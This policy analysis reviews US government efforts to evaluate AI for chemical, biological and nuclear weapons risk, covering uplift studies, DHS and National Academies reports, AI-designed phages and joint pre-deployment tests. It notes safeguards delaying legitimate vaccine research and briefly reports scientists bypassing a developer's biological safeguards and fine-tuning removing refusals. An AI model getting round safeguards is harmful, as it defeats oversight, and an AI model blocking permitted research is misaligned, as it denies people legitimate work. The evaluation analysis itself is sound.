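
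OpenAI planned to test both experts and novices on a range of tasks, which might include inserting foreign genes, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. Participants would use GPT-4o, which could process camera images of the bench and give spoken guidance. The study that appeared 17 months later was much smaller and used a different model. It tested only novices, on one task.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Everyone received the same equipment and materials. Over three days, the participants had to put a ready-made piece of DNA into bacteria, grow the bacteria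 that had taken it up, and switch on production of proinsulin, the protein from which cells make insulin. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Produced a sample in which the laboratory detected proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

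The researchers treat completion within two attempts as the overall result. The last row is arguably the better measure, because they define success in their methods as detecting the protein, and one person in each group completed every step without producing a detectable amount.

The ChatGPT group did better on every row, but with so few participants this is very weak evidence that the model helped. If the model had made no difference, and four of the ten participants were going to succeed at the first attempt anyway, a random split would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. The same calculation for the second row gives 50%. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistically significant results, and claim only that the results are consistent with uplift.

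Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier described the findings less carefully. Its July 2025 summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, said that they "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". A study of ten people can show how novices use a model, but not that the model made them more capable than the internet would have.

The task also had problems. Three of the five people without ChatGPT completed it, which left little room for a model to improve the results. An expert also briefly helped participants when they got stuck. This was a reasonable way to collect observations from every stage, but it blurs the comparison, since an attacker working alone would have no such help. The researchers acknowledge both problems and suggest that later studies use a time limit, missing materials or mislabeled samples to create difficulties that people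 without the model would find hard to diagnose.

In the preliminary sessions, volunteers found the version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch them distracting, and generally fell back on written instructions. The model also invented details of the equipment, and repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers conclude that if novices depend on a model to learn how to work a particular machine, a developer could have the model withhold that kind of instruction as a safeguard. The drawback is that honest students need the same help.

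Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. They say that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, so researchers should instead record in detail where people go wrong and how the model changes that. The case for detailed observation is good, but studies still need to produce numbers, because an official deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has to know roughly how much it helps. Random assignment can account for differences between people if a study has enough participants.

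A larger experiment soon showed that the statistical approach was at least feasible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized controlled trial of novices in a biology laboratory. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had used a model. The paper calls the trial the largest public one of its kind and places the Los Alamos study among earlier hands-on work that was rare, short or limited to ten people or fewer.

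Either kind of study is too slow to use on every new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that one could take weeks to months, and their own project took well over a year from announcement to publication. They propose running one or more large experiments, identifying exactly where a model helps, and turning those points into a benchmark of text, audio and video that can be run automatically on each new model. Section 4.1(b) called for this sort of tool, and the Los Alamos pilot was a step towards designing one.

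### Chemical weapons

The public record on chemistry is even thinner. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page about its national security work, says that NNSA leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, while the department "coordinates" assessments of chemical and biological threats across the government. That is a smaller role than the order gave it, since section 4.1(b) treated chemical and biological threats the same way as nuclear ones.

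Energy's general references to weapons of mass destruction would normally cover chemical weapons, but they don't include a named project, test set or result. This is only weak evidence that the department did nothing, because its laboratories employ many chemists, some of whom may have tested models in secret or under a program with another name. Officials did not claim a chemical evaluation by Energy in their statements of July and October 2024, although they had every reason to list the department's achievements in both.

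### The Livermore testbeds

The Department of Energy has since launched two testbeds that do not fill the gap, though they sound as if they might. Both come from Lawrence Livermore and the department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response.

The Mjölnir AI Testbed, which the office announced in April 2026, is for AI models that help run or plan the electricity grid. Users upload a model and subject it to simulated attacks, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it performs when something fails. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* says that utilities, grid operators, vendors and research organizations can use the platform to compare models. Unlike NNSA's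 tests, which concern how an attacker could use a model, Mjölnir measures how vulnerable the model itself is to attack.

Stormbreaker followed in July 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), it extends Mjölnir to language models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It tests them in simulated power systems and on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Users can change one thing at a time, such as the instructions or available tools, and measure the effect, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

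That last method would have suited the order's demand for tests that work on near-future models, because the task can always become harder as models improve. Stormbreaker can also show whether a model would be useful for attacking a power system, so it covers misuse as well as reliability.

Neither announcement mentions CBRN weapons or the 2023 order. The department credits Mjölnir to Trump's AI Action Plan and his Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The two testbeds match the parts of section 4.1(b) about critical infrastructure and energy security, but they appeared more than a year after the order was revoked.

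## What did the Homeland Security report and the National Academies study conclude?

The order's other two weapons assignments each led to a report. The Department of Homeland Security sent its report to the President in April 2024. In March 2025, about two months after Trump revoked the order, the National Academies published the study that the Defense Department had commissioned. Homeland Security covered AI broadly and concentrated on recommendations for government and industry. The Academies' committee mainly assessed the capabilities of one kind of AI, software trained on biological data. The two bodies disagree about whether to keep dangerous data away from AI models, and laboratory work has since made one of the committee's firmest findings out of date.

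### Finished in April, published in June

Homeland Security submitted its report by the deadline or very soon after. The report was due on Saturday, 27 April 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security (2024) announced on Monday, 29 April, that it had submitted it. The announcement included a link to read the report, but the link led to a fact sheet. Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) treated this as the report's release.

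The department published the full 24-page report almost eight weeks later. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, dates the release to Friday 21 June, while Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) dates it to Monday 24 June. The order had not required publication. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, publication followed "apparent suggestions from presidential advisers".

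CWMD, the Homeland Security office that wrote the report, consulted AI and CBRN experts from across the department, the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academics and third-party model evaluators, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). This group closely matches the order's list of people to consult.

### How CWMD saw the threat

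CWMD worried mainly that widely available AI would lower the barriers to a chemical or biological attack. The office was concerned about both general language models, such as ChatGPT, and specialized software. The specialized software includes biological design tools, foundation models trained on biological or chemical data, and retrosynthesis tools, which work backwards from a target molecule to the steps for making it.

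Language models and design tools help different people. A language model can explain things to someone who lacks training. A design tool can propose a molecule that nobody has made before, but using one and recognizing a good result takes some expertise. A safeguard that suits language models, such as a trained refusal, may do little for design tools.

Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports that CWMD thought some specialized chemical and biological models suffered from high failure rates, fabricated results and data of doubtful validity. CWMD expected further development to improve their accuracy. Axios noted that some AI experts were less sure, because a few of these errors may be central to how the models work.

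CWMD saw making a weapon as a real hurdle, even for someone with a good design, but one that "cloud labs" might help attackers get around. Customers operate these laboratories remotely, sending instructions for machines and staff to carry out. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) describes the office's concern that attackers could use cloud labs to develop parts of a weapon, possibly anonymously. CWMD also warned that wider use of AI could make known weaknesses in American rules on biological and chemical security more dangerous.

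The report was supposed to cover all CBRN threats, but it contains much less on radiological and nuclear weapons. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the department's WMD office, explained to Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI was further along in chemistry and biology, and that some models had already taken in chemical and biological formulas. The Department of Energy was also preparing a separate classified report on radiological and nuclear threats. Callahan was describing which problem would arrive first and did not rank the weapons by potential harm.

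She also told Nover that studying AI closely had left her "more sanguine". She said the technology was at an early stage, developers wanted to work with her office, and making a weapon remained hard. Her office wanted to take advantage of that difficulty by giving developers and others guidance on how to stop an attacker at any of several stages, from the search for a formula onward.

According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the report, CWMD found that developers had set up their own evaluations and red-teaming, but their approaches varied and they had uneven access to people who understood these weapons. Callahan told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job."

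### What CWMD recommended

The recommendations were not binding. The table lists the main ones, as FedScoop, Nextgov, MeriTalk and Axios reported them, and who would have had to act on each.

| Recommendation | Who would act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria for excluding or protecting sensitive chemical and biological data in public databases that AI could train on | Agencies and database owners | Voluntary |
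| Require extra credentials from users of high-risk scientific databases | Database owners | Voluntary |
| Write test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses" | Federal government | Advice to agencies |
| Create a standard framework for outside testing before release and for reporting hazards afterwards | Government and developers | Voluntary; extends the companies' pledges to the White House |
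| Carry out internal evaluation and red-teaming | Developers | Voluntary |
| Train evaluators and red-teamers on CBRN threats, if they pass background checks or hold clearances | Federal government | Advice to agencies |
| Develop "granular release practices" for source code and model weights | Developers, with government support | Voluntary |
| Protect weights from theft, leaks and reverse engineering | Developers | Voluntary |
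| Check the identity and purpose of people who use high-risk tools and services | Suppliers | Voluntary |
| Increase oversight of remote-controlled laboratories, and consider naming a responsible official in each biological laboratory | Government and laboratories | Voluntary |
| Offer a "safe harbor" to people who report problems | Government and organizations | Voluntary; immunity from prosecution might need regulation |
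| Agree on common rules for classifying information about AI and CBRN | Agencies | Advice to agencies |
| Add AI to biodefense plans and to threat reports shared with states, cities and tribes | Agencies | Advice to agencies |
| Educate policymakers, scientists and the public about the risks | A designated federal body | Advice to agencies |
| Develop AI tools to trace attacks to their source and monitor compliance with weapons treaties | Agencies | Advice to agencies |

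The test questions with thresholds came closest to the tools the Department of Energy had to build. With a threshold, a developer would know how bad an answer has to be before the model needs fixing, which a score alone does not show. The difficult part is choosing the threshold. FedScoop found it unclear what the recommendation would involve in practice.

The training proposal addressed the companies' shortage of people who can judge which answers are dangerous. The government could teach a limited group of testers what to look for once they had passed background checks and received clearances. This seems to be one of the more useful ideas on the list, and it would not need a new law.

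"Safe harbor" covered two situations. Callahan told Nover that she wanted laboratory staff and suppliers to report anything that seemed wrong, as in "if you see something, say something". She also wanted to protect anyone who reports having accidentally created a new threat, because a scientist in that position would otherwise have a good reason to keep quiet.

### Did the report do what the order asked?

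The order required Homeland Security to evaluate the potential for misuse, and its CWMD office did this by collecting expert judgement. Coverage of the report mentions no experiment, score or named model. This was partly because the report was due three months before the Department of Energy's tools. Without these details, readers have little way to tell how much a model would help an attacker, or whether the answer had changed since the previous year.

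CWMD largely did what it was asked to do on types of model. It identified broad classes and treated them differently, although a developer could not tell from the classes alone whether a particular product was dangerous.

The order also asked for recommendations on overseeing the training, deployment, publication and use of AI models. CWMD recommended data exclusion for training, outside tests before deployment, release practices for publication and customer checks for use. An obvious objection is that compliance would be voluntary. FedScoop reports that CWMD listed the lack of an overarching legal framework for AI research among the main challenges, but the office did not ask for one.

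Callahan answered that existing law offered more than people assumed. She pointed to export controls, intellectual property, technology transfer and criminal law, and told Nover companies that broke their voluntary commitments might face civil penalties. New rules could also lag behind the technology. Her office was therefore not seeking new powers "in the first instance", though it might seek them if it found gaps.

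That is a reasonable defense of moving quickly, but the laws she listed mostly deal with who may receive a technology or what happens after someone commits a crime. They do not require a developer to test a model before releasing it. The order did allow CWMD to choose voluntary oversight over regulation, since it asked for ways of "regulating or overseeing".

The sharpest public dispute was about open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Axios, researchers, startups and other firms want to inspect and build on models, while large companies profit from keeping theirs closed. Axios also reports that CWMD argued open models would make it easier to engineer dangerous agents. Callahan played this down in her interview with Nover, saying that open models were not the report's focus and that she cared more about what data a model was trained on than whether its weights were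 public.

Her position makes sense if developers can keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. Users who remove a downloaded model's refusals cannot as easily add the knowledge it lacks. But the National Academies' committee thought the proposal to exclude sensitive data was mostly unworkable.

### The National Academies' committee

Twelve experts wrote the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and Lynda Stuart, of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, led the committee. The members came from universities, a government genome laboratory and companies including Microsoft and Ginkgo Bioworks. Some worked for organizations that build or use the tools the study examined, which gave them expertise and perhaps a reason to see the benefits. But the members served as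 individuals, and nine outside experts reviewed the draft.

The committee read the published research and held three public meetings between August and October 2024, but did not look at classified information. The National Academies describe the result as a technology assessment, which is narrower than a threat assessment. It addresses only whether a tool could help design something harmful. The committee referred readers to a framework the Academies published in 2018 for the separate question of whether anyone has the skill, money and intent to turn the design into a weapon.

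General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were outside the scope of the National Academies study. The committee was asked to study tools trained on biological data, which the National Academies say needed more attention because most earlier risk assessments had looked at chatbots. That is a fair reason, but the order had asked how AI in general could increase biosecurity risks, with biological models as one example. As a result, neither document fully answered whether a chatbot could coach an untrained person through an attack, the question behind much of the worry in 2023. CWMD had relied on expert opinion, and the committee addressed the question only in passing.

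### What biological tools could and could not design

Scientists who engineer living things design something, build it, test whether it works and use what they learn to design the next version. The committee asked how much AI adds at each step beyond what scientists could do without it. It found that AI helped most with ideas and design, and to some extent with learning from results, but did not necessarily make building and testing easier.

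The committee then considered three harmful uses, from the simplest to the hardest.

Available tools could already design single molecules, including new proteins and modified versions of known toxins. The committee judged that the harm from a toxin would probably stay local, because toxins do not reproduce or spread from person to person. But a redesigned toxin may keep its shape while its sequence changes. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests largely by comparing them with the sequences of known dangerous agents, so they might miss an altered toxin. Whoever ordered the DNA would still have to produce the protein and find out whether it worked.

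The tools' ability to make an existing virus or bacterium more harmful was much less certain. They might predict specific features linked to virulence, the severity of the disease an agent causes. But virulence depends on many genes, the host and evolution, and the data were poor. According to the National Academies, one public repository held more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but scientists had matched only a small fraction of them with laboratory measurements of the virus's behavior.

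The committee illustrated the difficulty with adeno-associated viruses, a harmless group that cannot replicate on their own and that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Researchers have unusually good data on which human cells each variant enters, but they still could not ask a model for a variant that enters a chosen type of cell and expect it to work. They had to generate many candidates and narrow them down over repeated rounds of laboratory tests.

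The third use was designing a virus from scratch. The committee concluded that no available tool could do this and that no known dataset could train one that would. The National Academies called using protein-design models to design viruses that can replicate "far beyond the capabilities of existing tools". They also considered this the most serious possibility on the list, since a new virus could cause a pandemic and would be hard to counter without prior knowledge of it.

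The committee and Callahan agreed that physical production remained a major obstacle in every case. The Connected Ideas Project, a newsletter by one of the committee's members, defended the overall position as a truth "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed. Being moderate does not make the position accurate, but it rested on specific limits that later experiments could check.

### Should developers leave out dangerous data?

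CWMD wanted criteria for the "tactical exclusion" of sensitive data, such as sequence information linked to disease or toxicity. Excluding data is attractive because it happens before a model is trained and works for both closed and open models.

The committee had two main objections. First, it is hard to know which data are risky. Researchers usually cannot tell which parts of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. The National Academies give the example of a model that predicts whether a change makes a virus more virulent. The same ability helps scientists check that a virus used to carry a vaccine will not cause disease. No one can identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent the harmful use while preserving the beneficial one.

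The remaining option is to remove large amounts of data. The committee's second objection was that this would hold back useful research, because the best models depend on having as much data as possible. It instead wanted the government to treat biological databases as strategic assets and pay for more public data in forms that AI can use.

The objections are strong against a precise filter but weaker against a crude one. The National Academies acknowledge that developers can leave data on harmful agents out of training entirely, though this may reduce a model's performance on tasks such as vaccine design. Whether the exclusion is worthwhile depends on how much performance is lost and how much danger is removed, and the study measures neither. CWMD had asked only for criteria, so it may have been open to a narrow exclusion covering a few agents. Neither document resolves the dispute, though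 the committee argued its position much more fully.

Restrictions on users can also delay useful research. Researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, to develop an mpox vaccine had to wait several weeks for permission because its developers had planned to block work on certain viruses. A delay like that would matter in an outbreak. The case also complicates CWMD's proposal for customer checks, since the people with the best reasons to study a dangerous virus will often be the ones an automatic filter is most likely to flag.

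Determined users may also get around such limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic found that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm, and the case may suggest that the safeguards obstructed legitimate work.

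### The "if-then" plan

Only one of the committee's seven recommendations was about watching for dangerous AI. Three called for defensive work: research on infectious agents and disease monitoring, AI-designed vaccines and treatments, and a partnership with industry that the government could activate in an emergency. The other three were about producing and looking after biological data. The committee also concluded that the screening of DNA orders needed more research. No agency had to follow this advice or CWMD's.

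The National Academies study recommended that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute develop an "if-then" strategy for monitoring. Officials would decide beforehand which developments to look for and what to do when one appeared. For example, if good data linking viral sequences to virulence became available, they would test whether models could now predict virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, they would assess the risk that someone could use it to develop a weapon.

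The committee expected data collection to provide the early warning. AlphaFold became possible because scientists had spent decades collecting protein structures, about 200,000 by the National Academies' account. A comparable collection for viral traits would take years and be hard to miss. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from a University of Virginia author, praises the strategy for avoiding blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The commentary is right that rules tied to events are easier to justify than rules tied to forecasts.

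The committee recommended thresholds that would trigger a risk assessment but did not set any, so the plan lacks the numbers it needs. The National Academies also concede that nobody knows how to calculate how much data a given ability requires. Officials would have had to specify both halves of each "if-then" themselves. The committee chose two bodies for the job, and one of them, the AI Safety Institute, got a new name and mission statement less than three months later.

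### What later work has overtaken

The study's firmest finding was tested six months after the study appeared, in September 2025, when the preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* reported that AI had designed complete, working viruses. *Science* published the work in August 2026.

The viruses are bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria, not people. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used models that learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They had the models write whole genomes, using a well-known natural phage, ΦX174, as the template. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, the team synthesized nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 viable phages, a success rate of a little over 5%. A mixture of these phages killed strains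 of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174.

McCarty explains in *AI-Designed Phages* that before this, there was little evidence that AI could design a viable genome. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models involved, had earlier used it to write a yeast chromosome and small bacterial genomes, but those designs existed only on a computer. A genome is much harder to design than a protein because many genes have to work together.

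The statement that no AI tool can design a virus is therefore out of date, but the committee's narrower conclusion about agents that could cause an epidemic still holds. King and colleagues started from a template, so they did not strictly design a virus from scratch. They also chose a virus with a very short genome, and CAS notes that the number of designs a team must build and screen rises steeply as genomes get longer. The experiment supports the committee's point about physical testing, since about 95% of the designs did not work and the researchers could find that out only by making them.

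The result fits less well with the early-warning plan, because the committee expected a new kind of dataset, one linking viral sequences to traits, to come first. Genome language models learn mainly from sequences, which the National Academies had named as one of the few types of biological data already in good supply. An official watching only for new trait data would probably have missed this advance. The second half of the plan, which monitors what models can do, was better suited to detecting it. It is debatable whether the phages met the committee's test, which covered models that could "predictably" generate a new virus, because the committee did not say whether one success in about 19 attempts would count.

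The committee was in touch with this research through Brian Hie, the last author on the phage paper, who wrote the study's background report on AI models. The field probably moved faster than a committee can publish.

The National Academies committee wrote that language models "cannot reason well", citing work on planning problems. It expected them to improve and mentioned a new OpenAI model built for reasoning. Such models are now standard, and the statement no longer holds. This matters for biosecurity because the committee considered reasoning essential to planning an experiment.

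The committee also thought fully "self-driving" laboratories, where AI designs experiments and machines carry them out, were still in the future. By November 2026, the Congressional Research Service was describing the use of AI in autonomous laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation. It did not assess how many kinds of biology these laboratories can handle, so it is unclear how close they are to the fully automated cycle the committee had in mind. But the committee had listed automation as a development to monitor because it could weaken the physical barrier on which both documents relied, and CWMD's concern about remote laboratories looks well placed.

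The warning about redesigned toxins remains valid. The Congressional Research Service cites NIST's view that current screening tools might not detect some new DNA sequences of concern. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, who must verify both the customer and the sequence. The policy puts most of the burden on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools.

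Experts still disagree about how much AI adds. The same Congressional Research Service report notes that some play down its current abilities in biology, and that a design may be useless once someone makes it. CWMD held that view of many specialized models in 2024, and the phage experiment partly supports it, because most of the designs failed. But the failure rate is less reassuring than it was, because a laboratory that can build a few hundred designs needs only one to work.

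## How did the October 2024 memorandum divide the testing?

The 2023 order gave the Departments of Energy and Commerce overlapping testing work and did not settle which of them should approach a company about testing its model.

Section 4.8 of the order required a further document on AI and national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, covers visas, computing facilities, and military and intelligence use of AI, as well as testing. Its Section 3.3 divides the testing by subject and by level of secrecy.

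| Risk | Who leads unclassified tests | Who leads classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy, through NNSA | Energy, through NNSA |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Commerce, through AISI | Nobody; three agencies had to write a roadmap |
| Cyberattacks | Commerce, through AISI | The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence |
| Models that act on their own | Commerce, through AISI | Nobody |

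Developers could refuse to take part in any of this, because NSM-25 made both the classified and the unclassified testing voluntary.

### Commerce's tests before release

AISI became the government's main contact for AI developers, their "primary port of call" according to an unnamed senior official quoted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024). If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer. Agencies that ran or paid for safety tests had to send AISI the results within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed.

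The 30-day rule partly fixed a weakness in the order, which had no procedure for sharing results between departments. But it only required results to be sent to Commerce, and gave Energy no automatic right to see what companies had reported to Commerce about their own tests.

AISI had 180 days to "pursue" voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It could arguably have complied even if every company it asked refused. It had a good chance of cooperation, because Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, as Axios reported. The tests had to assess whether a model could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate the building of other models that could do these things.

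AISI had the same 180 days to issue guidance for developers on how to measure whether a model could enable biological and chemical weapons, and how to check whether safeguards work. It could build on a draft about managing misuse that NIST had published in July 2024.

AISI had to report to the President within 270 days and every year after that. Each report had to summarize AISI's findings, any fixes it thought necessary and how well they had worked. It also had to assess whether the testing methods were adequate, which was useful because readers who saw only the scores could easily overestimate what they prove.

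### A nuclear evaluation in 30 days

NNSA received the most detailed assignment. Within 120 days it had to "seek to develop" the ability to test quickly and systematically whether AI models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. Its testing facilities had to handle both classified and unclassified tests, including ones that use Restricted Data.

NSM-25 specified three things for NNSA to build:

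- Automated evaluations, which NNSA had to update regularly.
- An interface through which human experts could red-team a model.
- Technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the secure facilities quickly. These had to cover the government's own models, companies' private models and open-weight models.

The legal arrangements matter because a private model's weights are among its developer's most valuable property. A company would presumably want to know who could see the weights and what would happen to the tested copy afterwards, particularly once the machine holding it had also processed nuclear secrets.

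Within 180 days, NNSA had to use this equipment to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model no more than 30 days after receiving it "at an appropriate classification level". The wording required only one such evaluation by the 180-day deadline. The 30 days did not include time spent getting the model onto a suitable machine, which could take longer than the evaluation.

NNSA had to test the model both unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or make it better at a specialized subject, so a test of the unmodified model could miss what a determined group might do with stolen or downloaded weights.

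Suppose NNSA had a company's new model running on a classified machine on 1 June 2025. NNSA would finish the initial evaluation by 1 July, and AISI would receive the results by 31 July. The company could still release the model on 15 June, because NNSA's timetable was not tied to the release date.

Energy also had to send the President an assessment within 270 days and every year afterwards. In it, Energy had to summarize each evaluation, recommend any corrective action and judge whether its methods were adequate. The recommendations could include steps to prevent a model from disclosing Restricted Data. NSM-25 gave Energy no power to make a developer follow the recommendations. But a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, protects Restricted Data, so the government would arguably have had firmer legal ground for acting on a leak of nuclear secrets than on other dangerous answers.

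The 30-day target was ambitious compared with NNSA's ten-month pilot with Anthropic, although the pilot was also a first attempt to work out how to run such tests.

### Why biology and chemistry got only a roadmap

NSM-25 set deadlines for preparing classified biological and chemical tests, but not for running them. Energy, Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days to consult the Defense Department and write a roadmap for future tests. Energy then had until day 270 to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to conduct them, which it could do without testing a model. Homeland Security had a continuing duty to advise on whether proposed tests were feasible, supply information about threats and help interpret the results.

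The drafters did not explain why they asked for so much less on chemical and biological risks than on nuclear ones, but some of the reasons are fairly clear from the circumstances. NNSA was already testing Claude, and it had weapons experts with clearances and secure places for them to work. Knowledge of pathogens and toxic chemicals is more widely spread, and much of it is public, so somebody first had to decide which questions needed to be secret. The roadmap had to cover the scope, scale and priority of the tests, how to protect sensitive information and how to keep the testing going. Homeland Security had to judge feasibility, which suggests that the drafters were unsure which tests would work.

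The roadmap also had to include safeguards to keep the tests from being "misconstrued as offensive capability development". This is a serious problem for biology and chemistry especially. The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons, so secret NNSA research on how they work is unsurprising. But it has given up biological and chemical weapons and belongs to treaties that ban them. If its officials secretly ask a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, have experts grade the replies and keep the best ones, they create a file that a weapons program would want. A foreign government that heard about the work might not believe it was defensive.

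Fine-tuning makes this problem worse, because a thorough test of what an attacker could do with a modified model may require the government to train a model to be better at weapons tasks. Such training is easier to defend for nuclear weapons, at a laboratory that already works on them, than for biological weapons, which the United States has promised not to develop.

NSM-25 does not specify the safeguards. Testers could use harmless substitute tasks. They could also let outsiders review the work or brief allies on it, but either step would mean more people knew about the tests. The 2023 order had addressed the issue by stating that the Energy Department's work was "solely" for guarding against threats, which is unlikely to reassure a suspicious government.

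It was also unclear who was in charge. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats, in coordination with other agencies. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (Department of Energy, 2024) lists coordinating the assessment of these threats across the government as one of Energy's duties. Neither description fits the text of NSM-25 very well, because it 
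directs the agencies to write the roadmap together, assigns the pilot to Energy and makes Homeland Security an adviser.

This gave the Department of Energy a smaller role than the order had. The request for a pilot a year later suggests the department had little or no capacity for classified tests in these fields.

### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, 27 days after Biden signed NSM-25, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. AISI set up the taskforce to bring the agencies together, and chaired it. The other initial members were the Departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security (including its cybersecurity agency), and the National Institutes of Health, the main federal agency for medical research.

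The members planned to develop new evaluations and benchmarks, and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, on subjects including radiological, nuclear, chemical and biological security. Under the division of labor, AISI dealt with the companies while most of the weapons expertise was elsewhere. Joint work could in principle solve that problem.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, sent the head of its investment in generative AI and an applied research psychologist who led its work on AI literacy. One of them said that the taskforce gave AI safety experts an opportunity to evaluate models before deployment (PNNL, 2024). Both worked on AI, and the laboratory did not say whether its weapons specialists would also take part.

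TRAINS outlasted the administration that created it, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. NIST's announcement and later update do not describe a completed evaluation, so the group's growth is poor evidence of how much testing it did.

By December, the government was already drawing on experts from several agencies. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, AISI credits specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security with helping on biology. These agencies belonged to TRAINS, though NIST does not credit the taskforce itself.

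### What the joint tests found about biology

AISI tested two models with the UK AI Safety Institute, its counterpart in the British government. The developers saw results before release, and the institutes published their findings afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the findings followed on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the findings followed on 18 December.

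The institutes ran separate tests. The British institute withheld its biology results both times, so the published results are all American.

For both models, AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their technical report on Claude that models already did about as well as experts on many tests of textbook knowledge, so small improvements on those tests revealed little about risk. LAB-Bench instead tests skills such as finding the fault in a laboratory procedure. It includes scores from PhD-level experts for comparison.

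AISI used five of the eight categories, with 1,166 questions. It gave the models software for working with DNA in the two categories where the human experts also had tools. The table compares the models' accuracy with the experts'.

| Category | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences (with software) | 600 | Slightly better | Somewhat worse |
| Planning how to copy and join DNA (with software) | 33 | Much worse | Worse |
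| Laboratory procedures | 108 | Much worse | Worse |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Much worse | Worse |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

AISI thought sequences, DNA planning and laboratory procedures were the categories most relevant to biological risk. Claude's result on sequences depended on the software, and without it Claude fell well short of the experts. This is a good reason to test models with tools, since an attacker could use similar software.

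It's surprising that o1, the newer model, did worse than Claude on sequences. The version that AISI tested had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the testers' workarounds may not have fully fixed these problems. A score from an early version can therefore understate the abilities of the released model.

The number of attempts a model gets also matters. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) asked OpenAI's o1 each DNA-planning question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. With this scoring, o1 matched the experts. But there were only 33 questions, so a score of 50% would have a standard error of almost nine percentage points, and small differences in this category mean very little.

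AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions to check whether the answer choices were helping the models. O1 and the other models had to supply their own answers, and most scores fell. Some of the drop came from strict marking, which counted o1 wrong for giving a length of 380 instead of 379. An error of that size could be harmless in some laboratory work, so the rewritten test may have understated the models' ability as much as the multiple-choice version overstated it.

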